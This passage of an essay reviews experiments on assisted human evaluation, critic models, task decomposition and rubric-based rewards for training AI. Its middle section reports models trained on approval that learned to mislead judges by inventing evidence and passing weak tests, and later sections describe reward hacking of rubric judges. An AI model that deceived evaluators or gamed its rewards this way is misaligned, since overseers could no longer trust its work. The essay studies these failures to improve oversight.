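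A larger budget also helps only if adding levels improves the verdict. The film experiment is the only one of these that compared depths, and it found almost no gain from the second level, even though some judges at that level saw more text. Larger trees would reject more true claims unless smaller steps also made judges much more reliable. Ought expected smaller steps to do this, and a fair test would have to measure whether they do.

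The experiments are therefore weak evidence that hard thinking cannot be divided, and stronger evidence that people do not easily divide it well. This matters for Leike's version of the method, in which a human expert initially chooses how to divide the task. Ought's staff knew the film reviews thoroughly and still wrote arguments that misled the judges.

Looking back in 2022, Ought said that choosing a suitable task had been about as hard as designing the method. When an experiment failed, Ought could not tell whether a simpler task would have been a better test or the method did not work. It called its findings "brittle" and doubted that they would hold in real use. By then it was building a research assistant called Elicit, in which language models did the small pieces of work.

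## Does help with the parts make people better judges of the whole?

By 2021 language models could do some of the small reasoning tasks that Ought had given to people, so researchers could start testing whether a model's help improves people's judgements. Leike, by then at OpenAI, took part in three of the main experiments.

### A tree of summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise whole books, mostly novels. They divided the job into parts for two reasons. A person needed more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, so collecting enough judgements from people who had read the books would have been very expensive. GPT-3 could also take in only 2,048 tokens at once, which is a few pages.

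1. A simple program cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens, or roughly 450 words. An average book gives about 200 passages.
2. The model summarises each passage in at most 128 tokens. It also sees its summaries of the preceding passages, so that it has some idea of the story so far.
3. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries together, and the model summarises the result as though it were another passage.
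4. The process repeats until one summary is left, usually after two more rounds.

At every level, a paid labeller read the text the model had just summarised, compared two summaries of it and chose the better one. A reward model learned from these choices. At the bottom of the tree the text was a passage from the book, but higher up it was a series of the model's own summaries, and the labeller judged the new summary only against those. A labeller could therefore assess a summary of half a novel in minutes without having read any of it. But if an early summary named the wrong murderer, labellers would treat a later summary that repeated the mistake as accurate.

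For the final test, Wu and colleagues used 40 popular books from 2020, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and just over 15% scored 5, but on average its summaries were much worse than the ones people wrote.

The labellers also gave the summaries of whole books lower scores than summaries received at any single level of the tree. Each summary could be a fair account of the text directly beneath it while the final summary was a poor account of the book. This is direct evidence against the claim that if the parts are judged good, the whole will be too, at least for this way of dividing a book.

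Some of the errors came from missing context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, and the model reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also expected the model to struggle with mysteries, where a detail matters only in light of a later chapter, and with feelings that build up through signs too small to appear in any chapter summary. A version of the model trained only to imitate labellers summarised Barack Obama's memoir and introduced a woman called Laura, who has breast cancer, without explaining why she is there.

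The design caused part of this. Wu and colleagues would have preferred labellers to judge each summary against the book itself, using the lower-level summaries as an aid. That would have been much closer to recursive reward modelling, but the models could not process enough text at once. Many current models can process a whole novel, so a model helping a labeller no longer has to work from a single passage. The final ratings also measured the quality of the summaries, so they don't show whether the tree of summaries made anyone a better judge.

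### Pointing out flaws

A year later, an overlapping group at OpenAI tried a simpler kind of help. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained a model to write short criticisms of answers to questions about a text (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). In one example, the question is where a story about a quiet king is set, and the answer describes a medieval kingdom. A useful critique is that the answer should mention that the kingdom is in a video game.

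In the experiment, labellers listed every flaw they could find in an answer. Half of them also saw eight critiques by the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. The answers came from the same model, from people doing their best, or from people who had planted a subtle flaw.

Labellers who had help found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. They also became stricter, finding fault with 78% of the model's answers, compared with 54% without help, and giving an average score of 4.9 out of 7 rather than 5.6.

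In a study by Saunders and colleagues, labellers found planted flaws 45% of the time with help and 27% of the time without it. But people with help might adopt criticisms that sound right and aren't, so making more criticisms doesn't necessarily mean judging better. To check this, the researchers asked the people who had planted the flaws to review the results. These reviewers considered 71% of the assisted criticisms valid, against 73% of the unassisted ones, so the additional criticisms were about as sound as the rest.

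The evidence on overall verdicts is weaker. Before settling on flaw-finding, the team had asked labellers which of two answers was better, and judged their accuracy against the combined opinion of five unassisted people. Critiques written by people made individual labellers significantly more accurate, but the model's critiques produced only small improvements that could have been due to chance. The team dropped the experiment because measuring the effect took too much labelling. Reward models often learn from this kind of comparison, so the abandoned experiment is more directly relevant to training than the 50% figure.

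The task was also easy. People needed at most ten minutes to judge an answer without help, which left little room for help to make a difference. Saunders and colleagues thought help would matter more on harder tasks, but they warned that a positive result on an easy task might not carry over to harder ones.

### Flaws that a model detects but does not state

Leike relied on a comparison from the critique study when he doubted that models often detect flaws they cannot explain. Saunders and colleagues had a model write two answers to the same question, then chose between them in two ways.

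- **By the model's own score.** The model estimates how likely each answer is to contain a flaw, and the experimenters keep the answer with the lower estimate.
- **By the model's critiques.** The model writes a critique of each answer, a person decides whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the experimenters keep the answer with the less serious one.

People then rate the chosen answers. For summaries, choosing by the model's scores gave better answers than choosing by its critiques. This gap worried Leike because it did not shrink as models grew. There was also a gap for a logic puzzle. For addition and a set of reading comprehension questions, the critiques did better than the scores, perhaps because an automatic checker that knew the right answers judged each critique. So the size of the gap depends on the task, and the results give no reason to expect larger models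 to close it by themselves.

A gap can exist even when the model is not withholding a reason. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognise the writing style of a labeller whose answers are often flawed. It would then be right to mark the answer down without having found a flaw in it, but it would have no evidence about that particular answer to give the judge. Their models had also learned only by imitating people. Training by reward could narrow the gap if the reward favours models that report what they detect, or widen it if the reward favours answers whose flaws are hard to describe.

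### Critics for computer code

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) then tried critics on real work. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, they trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to review code that ChatGPT had written for its users. They used reinforcement learning, with rewards based on people's ratings of the critiques.

In the earlier experiment, nobody knew for certain which flaws an answer contained. McAleese and colleagues addressed this by paying programmers to insert subtle bugs into working answers and describe each one. In a similar example from the paper, a program is supposed to open files only from a folder called "safedir", but it checks only the first characters of the file's location, so it would also accept a folder called "safedir2". Raters can check whether a critique mentions the known bug, which is a more reliable basis for ratings than how convincing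 the reviewer sounds.

Human reviewers with a median of five years' Python experience spent about 50 minutes on each answer, but they caught far fewer of the planted bugs than CriticGPT, and fewer than ordinary ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues thought this was mainly because people wrote shorter reviews, and secondly because they were unfamiliar with particular software libraries. For naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

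CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. When it listed more problems, it was more likely to include both the real bug and an invented one. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's draft often deleted comments and less often added their own. Their reviews were about as complete as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented bugs. People mostly contributed by filtering, which works as long as they can tell real bugs from invented ones.

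McAleese and colleagues did not test whether better reviews lead to better systems. The ideal experiment would train one system on judgements made with the critic's help and another on judgements made without it, then compare the programs the two systems write, but the researchers considered this too expensive. They also warned that the critic might add consistent mistakes of its own to people's judgements.

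They described critiques as only the first step of recursive reward modelling and did not know when a second step would be worthwhile. Saunders and colleagues had already proposed a second step, training critics of critics. In both of their experiments, however, people judged the critiques without that help.

### Dividing a program so that people can repair it

One way to help a judge is to give a critique that describes what is wrong. Another is to rearrange the result so that the judge can find the fault. Wu and colleagues had divided books by a fixed rule, and asked whether a model could learn to make better divisions. *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 30 programmers, 11 of them experts, who tried to repair faulty programs that GPT-4 had written for competition problems.

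Some participants received the program as GPT-4 had written it. Others received a version that GPT-4 had rewritten as several small functions, each with a description of what it did. The researchers kept a rewritten version only if it gave the same outputs as the original on the test cases, so the rewriting made the layout clearer but did not correct any errors on those tests.

Wen and colleagues had people repair programs divided in different ways to find out which divisions help. They recorded how quickly the programs improved and asked the participants what had helped or hindered them. Five pairs of better and worse divisions were enough for GPT-4 to learn to criticise, revise and rank new ones.

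| Participants | Repaired fully, original layout | Repaired fully, learned division |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 30% | 63.3% |
| Experts | 56.7% | 90% |

Non-experts also took only 12 minutes to bring their programs to a standard that had taken 40 minutes with the original layout. The division made a large difference on hard problems but little on easy ones.

How the researchers divided the programs mattered. A mechanical rule that turned every loop and condition into a separate function helped less, even though GPT-4 wrote descriptions for those functions too, so the descriptions alone don't explain the benefit. People who compared two divisions without trying to repair either program picked the more helpful one 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4 picked it 78.1% of the time after seeing the examples. Leike had expected that human experts would at first set the divisions by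 hand. This result suggests that a model may do this better, provided that someone measures which divisions help.

A good division can even expose a fault in how the parts relate. One problem involved a set of doors that affect each other. In the divided program, one function changed the state of a single door and another applied it to each door in turn. Readers could see from this outline alone that the program wrongly treated the doors as independent. In another program, two functions handled two special cases, and people quickly noticed that a third was missing.

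This is the strongest evidence that dividing a result helps people deal with it, but the task was somewhat easier than judging. The participants were looking for a fault that was certain to exist, in programs they could run and test. A judge who has to decide whether there is a fault may stop looking too early. Wen and colleagues also did not include programs with the kind of subtle errors that people tend to overlook.

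They did test models as judges of whether a program was correct. On one set of problems, dividing GPT-4's programs into parts raised the accuracy of a weaker model, GPT-3.5, from 6.1% to 22.4%. That is a large improvement, but GPT-3.5 was still less accurate than a coin toss.

### Systems trained to win approval

Recursive reward modelling would train the system under review to satisfy the assisted judges, but the systems reviewed in the critique and program-repair experiments had not been trained that way.

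Several of the same researchers measured this effect on judges who had no AI help. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two small language models with rewards based on human approval. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. People judged work that the models produced before and after training. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and they could consult the passage and run the programs.

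| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Judges' errors, before and after | Wrong results accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions; people's verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions; people's general preferences between chatbots | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs; passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | Up by 18.3 points |

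The models became more convincing but hardly more correct. In the first row, the judges ended up doing worse than chance at choosing between the two possible answers. The trained model had learned to quote selectively, invent evidence, and build consistent arguments for false conclusions.

The programs show how a model can exploit a judgement made in parts. The judges typically wrote two or three simple tests for each program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing two simple tests. After training, the model wrote programs that were harder to read and partly wrong, but that passed the tests people used. A judge could assess every test correctly and still misjudge the program, because the tests left out the cases in which it failed.

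The researchers also tried a probe, a tool for detecting signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It almost perfectly identified a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code when given a signal, but it did no better than chance on these models, which nobody had trained to deceive.

The judges had little time and no critic, so the experiment doesn't show that a system could learn to fool assisted judges as easily. A critic might well have pointed out the invented evidence. But the experiment does give good reason to doubt any estimate of how much assistance helps if the system under review has not yet trained against the assisted judges. For instance, labellers with critiques found 45% of planted flaws, but people had made up those flaws in one attempt. A system rewarded whenever its flaws got past the same labellers and critic would tend to produce more of the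 kind they missed.

### When the helper knows more than the judge

In recursive reward modelling, the helper will often know more than the judge. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied this situation with 192 people. Each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants made a guess, discussed the question with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and then answered again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right, and the researchers had chosen questions so that its first answer was right on three out of four.

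People were right about 56% of the time before the conversation and 71% of the time after it. The model alone scored 75%, so people would still have done better by always accepting its answer. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no clear advantage overall.

Always accepting the model's answer gives an accuracy score that is hard to beat, but it is useless as a training signal because good and bad work get the same reward. A judge is useful for training if they reject wrong answers more readily than right ones, and to some extent people did. Recchia and colleagues measured confidence in log-odds and found that people moved towards the model's first answer by 1.51 when it was right and by 0.80 when it was wrong. Their verdicts therefore contained some information about which answers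 were right, even though they scored lower than the model.

How they did this is less encouraging. In 72 conversations, the person ended up right although the model had started out wrong. In 20 of these, the model simply gave the right answer when asked. In 40, people noticed contradictions in the model's answers or worked out the right answer from several of its responses. A stronger or more consistent model would make fewer such slips, so a judge who depends on them would lose the main way of noticing that something is wrong.

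In a second study, people used the internet to check longer answers by GPT-4. One group also had guidance from GPT-4 on how to research its claims, which is close to Leike's idea of a helper that tells the user how to check a report. The guidance didn't help overall. After their research, both groups were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a more hopeful experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people talking to a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. On the factual questions, people who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to be right. This pattern fits a strategy of answering when they know the subject and otherwise accepting the model's answer. That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't.

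Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), whose results Recchia and colleagues summarise, found much the same in a wider review of 106 experiments on people working with AI systems. The combination usually did better than either alone when people were better than the system, but worse than the system alone when the system was better. Most of these experiments were not about supervising AI, and the review found no overall loss in the studies from 2022 and 2023, so the pattern may depend on how people use the help.

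Debate is one way to use a strong helper more safely. In experiments by Khan and colleagues (2024), a single AI adviser argued for an answer that was right only half the time. According to Recchia and colleagues, stronger advisers made the judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often. But McAleese and colleagues report that when two AI systems argued against each other, more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. Most of this work used questions about short science fiction stories, where a debater can quote the text to settle a dispute. Questions about whether an argument is sound or a plan is wise often can't be settled by quoting a text.

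All these experiments used GPT-4 or weaker models. Today's systems are much stronger, so they can probably find more real flaws than CriticGPT did. But fewer people can now judge whether an objection is right, and the results from 2022 to 2025 don't show which change has the larger effect.

### Division or a second opinion?

Some of the benefit of assistance might come just from a second look at the work. The planted flaws in the critique experiment allow a rough check. One unassisted labeller found a planted flaw 27% of the time. If two labellers worked separately and their chances were independent, at least one would find it 1 − 0.73² ≈ 47% of the time, though the true figure would probably be somewhat lower because some flaws are harder for everyone. A labeller with the model's critiques found it 45% of the time, so the model seems to have added about as much as a second person would have.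 That saves a second person's time, but it is not evidence that dividing the task helps.

McAleese and colleagues come closer to comparing a critic with a second person. They looked at ChatGPT answers that one labeller had rated flawless. When a critic reported a problem, a second person who saw the critique marked the answer down substantially in 24% of cases. Without a critique, a second person marked down 6%. These figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only the answers that the critic had flagged. If the critic flagged a quarter of all the answers, reviewers who saw its critiques would have marked down about 6% of the total, the same as without a critique. The critic did better only if it flagged more than a quarter.

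The program-repair experiment is the best evidence that dividing a task can itself help, because the rewritten programs contained no opinion about where the fault was. But Ought's experiment with film reviews found almost no gain from adding subclaims to an argument that already had quotations. Division may work better for programs because each function has inputs and outputs that a person can test separately, unlike a subclaim about a reviewer's attitude.

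An experiment could separate the two effects by giving three groups of judges the same helper and the same time. One group would see the helper's overall verdict with its reasons, one would see its answers to narrower questions, and one would see the result divided into parts without comment. The system under review would also need to have trained against each kind of judge, since a form of help that works well on systems without that training might be the easiest to exploit.

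If most of the gain came from having a second opinion, assisted evaluation would still be useful as long as judges could tell sound objections from invented ones. Once the objections became too technical for judges to do that, people would have to divide the evaluation into parts.

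## Do lists of criteria capture what makes a result good?

The most direct use of the decomposition hypothesis in current AI training is the rubric, a written list of criteria that a judge scores one at a time. AI developers use rubrics to test models and to train them on work that has no answer key, such as giving medical advice. Experiments with rubrics test whether a list can cover what matters and whether the scores combine into the right verdict. They do not test people's judgement, because the judge is usually another AI model.

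### How a rubric becomes a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe a training method that works as follows.

1. An expert or a strong AI model writes a list of criteria for one particular question. Their medical and science questions had seven or eight criteria each on average.
2. The writer labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The researchers turned these labels into weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.
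3. The model in training writes 16 answers to the question. For each answer, a judge model marks every criterion as met or not met.
4. The reward for an answer is the total weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.
5. Training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely, and the others less likely.

With these weights, a worse answer can score higher than a better one. Suppose a parent writes that their six-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5°C and asks what to do. Fever at that age can be a sign of a serious infection, so the baby needs to see a doctor urgently.

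| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the baby needs to see a doctor urgently | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Lists warning signs, such as trouble breathing | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains how to take a baby's temperature | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Explains how to keep the baby hydrated | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 1.7 / 3.1 = 0.55 | 2.1 / 3.1 = 0.68 |

A doctor would prefer answer A, because answer B might lead the parent to wait, but training would make answers like B more likely. The mistake comes from adding up the marks, which lets two pieces of minor advice outweigh the urgent one. The list includes the most important point, and the judge has marked every criterion correctly. A weight above 1.4 on seeing a doctor would fix this case, but a longer list would need a higher weight, and the list's writer would have to know in advance which criterion deserved it.

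Gunjal and colleagues also tried a method without a fixed sum, in which the judge read the whole answer alongside the criteria and gave it one score from 1 to 10. The criteria then aided a single judgement, like the plot summary in the 2018 paper's example of the novel.

### What a list adds to one overall score

In one experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on conversations from HealthBench, a test of medical advice, and tested it on 1,000 others. The judge always gave one overall score, but the information it received varied.

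| What the judge had in view | Score of the trained model |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| Criteria that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Criteria that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Criteria that clinicians wrote | 34.8% |

In a similar run, GPT-4o-mini wrote the criteria without a reference answer and also served as the judge, and the trained model still reached 32.7%. This is good evidence that spelling out the criteria first can improve a judgement, even when their writer knows no more than the judge.

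Lists tailored to each question worked better than using one generic list for every question, with items such as "response is concise". The importance labels made little difference, and the trained model scored slightly higher without them (38.8% against 37.2%). Giving the judge a list improved its judging, but letting it combine the criteria into one overall score worked better than using the weighted sum.

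HealthBench scores answers against criteria, which favours models trained on criteria. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini also judged answers in both training and the final test, so a model that had learned what GPT-4o-mini rates highly would have scored well. A multiple-choice science test with an answer key avoids both problems. On that test, training with criteria beat training on an overall score alone by up to 7% in relative terms, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

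### Criteria from doctors and from the authors of papers

Gunjal and colleagues had AI models write their training criteria, about 150,000 for medicine and a similar number for science, using reference answers in place of experts. For HealthBench, clinicians wrote the criteria, about 48,000 for 5,000 conversations.

AI judges apply such criteria about as consistently as people do. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared three leading models with human graders on medical and science criteria. The models scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of a grader's passes that are correct with the share of true passes it finds. These scores are within the range reported for agreement between human graders on HealthBench and a similar test.

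Gunjal and colleagues tested what criteria add to a single score on HealthBench questions by pairing practitioner-approved answers with deliberately worsened versions. Judge models of every size recognised the approved answer more often when given criteria, and small models improved the most.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, applies the same idea to a much larger task, in which an AI agent has to reproduce machine-learning research from scratch. The team chose 20 papers and worked with an author of each one for several weeks to write its rubric. Each rubric is a tree, with the requirement that the agent has reproduced the paper's main contributions at the top. The team kept dividing requirements into smaller ones until an expert could check each in less than 15 minutes. This produced 8,316 requirements, ranging from 69 in the shortest rubric to 1,963 in the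 longest. The score for each branch is the weighted average of the scores below it.

An expert needs tens of hours to grade one attempt. A grader based on OpenAI's o3-mini graded one for about $66 and reached an F1 of 0.83 against human grades, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. It scored highest when judging whether the results matched the paper's (0.94) and lowest when judging whether the code was correct (0.72).

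PaperBench is perhaps the clearest success in dividing an evaluation of research into parts, but whether a paper has been reproduced is an unusually easy question to divide, because the paper already exists and its author can say what counts as reproducing it. None of PaperBench's requirements concerns whether the research was interesting or worth doing, although the 2018 paper includes this in its list of criteria for judging a research paper.

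The average can also hide a failure. In one set of runs, OpenAI's o1 scored 24.4% overall. By weight, it met 43.3% of the requirements for writing code and none of those for matching the paper's results. Starace and colleagues included the coding requirements to give credit for partial progress, and the score is a reasonable measure of that progress. But it would mislead someone who wanted to know whether o1 had reproduced any of the findings.

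Starace and colleagues tried coarser grading, though they did not compare their rubrics with a single overall score. For one attempt, they merged everything below the third level of the tree, so that the grader judged whole groups of requirements at once. This made grading ten times cheaper and changed the total score only slightly, but they saw other cases where it worked badly. They expect that better judges will not need such finely divided rubrics. This fits the finding that criteria help small judges most, and it suggests that finely divided rubrics help partly by making up for a weak judge.

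### What happens when a model trains against the list

A list of criteria that works well for grading may work badly as a reward, because training changes the answers that the judge has to grade. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured this by grading the same answers with two judges. GPT-4o-mini provided the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that cost 20 times as much, graded answers to a separate set of test questions every 20 training steps.

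Both scores rose at first. In medicine, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then fell, while the training judge's score on the same test kept rising to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. If the training judge had only scored answers too high throughout, the two curves would not have moved in opposite directions.

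Mahmoud and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*, separated two causes. One is that the judge wrongly marks criteria as met. To measure this, they counted how many of a model's newly met criteria all three models on a panel of stronger judges rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share rejected in medicine rose from 39% to 65% during training. The mistakes followed a pattern. For instance, when a criterion required both a recommendation and the reason for it, the judge would accept the recommendation alone. With a stronger training judge, the panel rejected only 15–21% of newly met criteria, and the share did not grow.

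The other cause is the list itself, which remained a problem even with a better judge. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical model trained with the stronger judge against answers from the same model before training. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when it was given the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it was not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were 1.07 points more complete, but 0.85 points less factually correct, 1.10 less relevant and 2.91 less concise.

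The contents of the rubrics probably explain the decline. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that an answer meets by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% was on being correct or on leaving something out. The lists are incomplete because it is easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways an answer can mislead. But Mahmoud and colleagues found only a correlation, and did not test whether rebalancing the criteria would stop the decline.

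### Is the list at fault, or the sum?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows that adding up the marks can make answers worse even when the criteria stay the same. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical rubrics and measured the coverage and appropriateness of its answers. Coverage was the share of HealthBench's detailed criteria that the answers met. Appropriateness was whether an answer made the right decision for that user, scored on separate criteria that doctors had written and that were not used in training.

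Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case. One required that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long text.

The incentive was already visible before training. The researchers edited 300 of the original model's answers and recorded how the reward changed. Naming one more specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, and adding an unnecessary, risky test did not lower it. A model could therefore drop the key advice, name one extra item, and receive a higher reward.

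They then tested other explanations. Making the answers 42% shorter did not restore appropriateness, so length alone was not the cause. Grouping the same criteria, so that a group counts only if the answer meets every criterion in it, recovered a third of the loss. Having the judge score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40% of it.

Grouping would correct the order in the earlier example. Suppose seeing a doctor and knowing the warning signs form one group, and the two pieces of practical advice form another. Answer A still earns 1.7 out of 3.1, or 0.55. Answer B fails the first group and keeps only 1.4, or 0.45. But an answer that said only "see a doctor now" would earn nothing and still lose to answer B. Deciding which criteria belong together also requires much the same understanding of the task as choosing good weights.

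The damage also depended on the kind of work. The researchers gave two AI judges pairs of answers and no rubric, and recorded how often each judge preferred the original model's answer.

| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the original | GPT-5.6-luna preferred the original |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

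Rubric training therefore doesn't always make answers worse. On writing tasks, both judges almost always preferred the trained model, although AI judges may share tastes that human readers do not. The judges' extreme disagreement on science tasks shows how much a conclusion can depend on which model does the judging.

All these experiments trained fairly small models against an automatic judge, without human oversight. In recursive reward modelling, a person would keep giving feedback and might well mark down a 10,000-character reply to a five-word message. The experiments are strong evidence against relying on a fixed list and a weighted sum, but weaker evidence against using criteria to inform a person's overall judgement. In both studies that compared the two methods, scoring the list as a whole did at least as well as a weighted sum.

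### Attempts to repair rubrics

Researchers have measured several remedies, and each helps to some extent.

| Remedy | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger training judge (Mahmoud and colleagues) | GPT-OSS-120B replaces GPT-4o-mini | The loss in overall quality, on a seven-point scale, shrinks from 2.26 to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science |
| Random omission (Yang and colleagues) | Each training step ignores about half of the criteria, chosen at random | Late in training, the stronger judge's score is 30.1% instead of 28.2% in medicine, and 57.4% instead of 50.4% in science |
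| Groups with failure clauses (*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*) | Criteria count only as a group, and a serious fault cancels the group | Appropriateness is 36.8 instead of 26.0, and coverage is 35.0 instead of 32.1 |

Randomly omitting criteria works because no criterion counts towards the reward at every step, so a shortcut that satisfies only one of them is rewarded less reliably. But it can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions. It also barely changed the best score that the models reached during training, and mostly slowed the decline afterwards. Developers could do about as well by stopping training at the peak, if they knew when it came.

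Mahmoud and colleagues estimated this without a stronger judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. Because the panel also used the rubric, the method detects when the judge has begun to overrate the model's answers, but not when the rubric itself has stopped being a good measure of quality.

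The groups with failure clauses come closest to repairing the sum, but the resulting model still scored far below the original model's 54.1 for appropriateness. The original's cautious answers met few of the detailed criteria, so the researchers describe this as a trade-off between the two measures.

Other methods change the criteria. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises them during training in response to the model's errors and adjusts the weights of groups of criteria, while keeping what the original rubric was meant to require. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the criteria and repairs them before training starts. Revision during training resembles the continuing feedback that Leike and colleagues recommended. It also can fix only faults that the reviser can recognise.

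### Scoring the steps or only the outcome

A rubric can include criteria for the reasoning steps as well as the final result. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, points out that a reward for the right final answer carries no information about the reasoning behind it. A model can reach the answer by a lucky mistake and still receive full marks. The survey describes mathematics rubrics that penalise such mistakes.

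Scoring the steps can create the opposite problem, as in one of Gunjal and colleagues' medical rubrics. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives a total of 780 units, but the reference answer recommends about 150 because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous.

An answer could apply the formula, use the patient's figures correctly and interpret the blood test, but recommend all 780 units. With the researchers' weights, it would earn 2.0 points from these three criteria, while an answer that gives only the correct dose would earn 1.0. Another criterion, worth 0.9, concerns the danger of correcting too fast. Even if the judge awarded it only to the safe answer, that answer would total 1.9, and the dangerous one would still score slightly higher. A reward for the outcome alone would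 distinguish the two answers, but it would also give full marks to someone who had guessed 150.

Whether to score outcomes or individual steps depends partly on whether, and when, anyone can check the outcome. If a complete set of tests can show whether a program works, scoring the outcome takes little effort and leaves the model free to find its own method. An expert scoring each step might have rejected AlphaGo's famous move. But some outcomes become visible too late. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent acting in a financial account may repeat or compound an error before a person notices it.

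Step scores also identify more precisely what the model should change. If ten people work on a project and one of them ruins it, a reward based only on the outcome penalises all ten. Scoring each contribution avoids this, but somebody has to judge each one reliably. Gunjal and colleagues describe step-by-step supervision as denser guidance that requires a lot of labelling.

### A model that writes its own criteria

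In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce that cost by training one model to divide a task, solve the parts and judge the solutions. They also used Qwen3-4B.

1. The model receives a task and can hand part of it to a fresh copy of itself, which can divide its part again.
2. Before the copy starts, the model writes a weighted rubric for that part. It can't change the rubric afterwards to suit the result.
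3. Another call to the same model scores the finished part against the rubric. A part that the copy failed to complete gets zero.
4. The score becomes the reward for solving that part. The reward for the whole task comes from a program that checks the final outcome.

If the model were rewarded only for high scores, it could learn to write easy rubrics, so Lyu and colleagues trained rubric writing separately. The model attempted the same part several times, and a program or an outside AI judge determined which attempts succeeded. The model received a higher reward for a rubric under which successful attempts scored clearly higher than failed ones.

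The model also earned a reward for how it divided the task. If the whole task succeeded, this reward was the share of the smallest pieces of work that came from the part the model handed over. For example, handing over a part that led to four of the eight smallest pieces earned 0.5. If the task failed, the reward was zero.

The model was tested on two text games. In the crafting game, the agent makes an item from simpler items, and a program can check each part separately. In the coordination game, parts depend on one another through shared resources and chains of earlier actions. The table gives average success rates, starting with those of an earlier method that labels each part as a success or a failure.

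| How the model trained | Crafting | Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Success-or-failure label for each part | 68.9% | 51.9% |
| Scores from its own rubrics, without training in rubric writing | 72.3% | 51.1% |
| The same, with training in rubric writing | 74.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, with a reward for dividing the task | 74.3% | 65.1% |

Training the model to write rubrics accounted for most of the improvement. On the coordination game, scores from untrained rubrics did no better than simple labels, so more detailed feedback on the parts helped only when it matched actual success. When Lyu and colleagues added a reward for rubrics whose scores were widely spread, success on the crafting game fell from 74.8% to 65.8%, because such rubrics can still rank the attempts in the wrong order.

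The reward for dividing the task made no clear difference on crafting tasks, whose parts were nearly independent. It helped on coordination tasks, whose parts interacted, and success on the hardest of these rose from 5.4% to 22.9%. How a task is divided matters more when its parts interact, because a poor division can leave one copy waiting for something that another has already used up. Many divisions work about equally well if the parts are independent.

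This finding is less secure than the one about rubric writing. Success on medium coordination tasks fell from 92.6% to 85.0%, and the complete method was run only three times, with considerable variation in its average. The reward is also a crude measure of how well a task is divided. A model that handed the entire task to one copy would get full credit under the formula if the copy succeeded.

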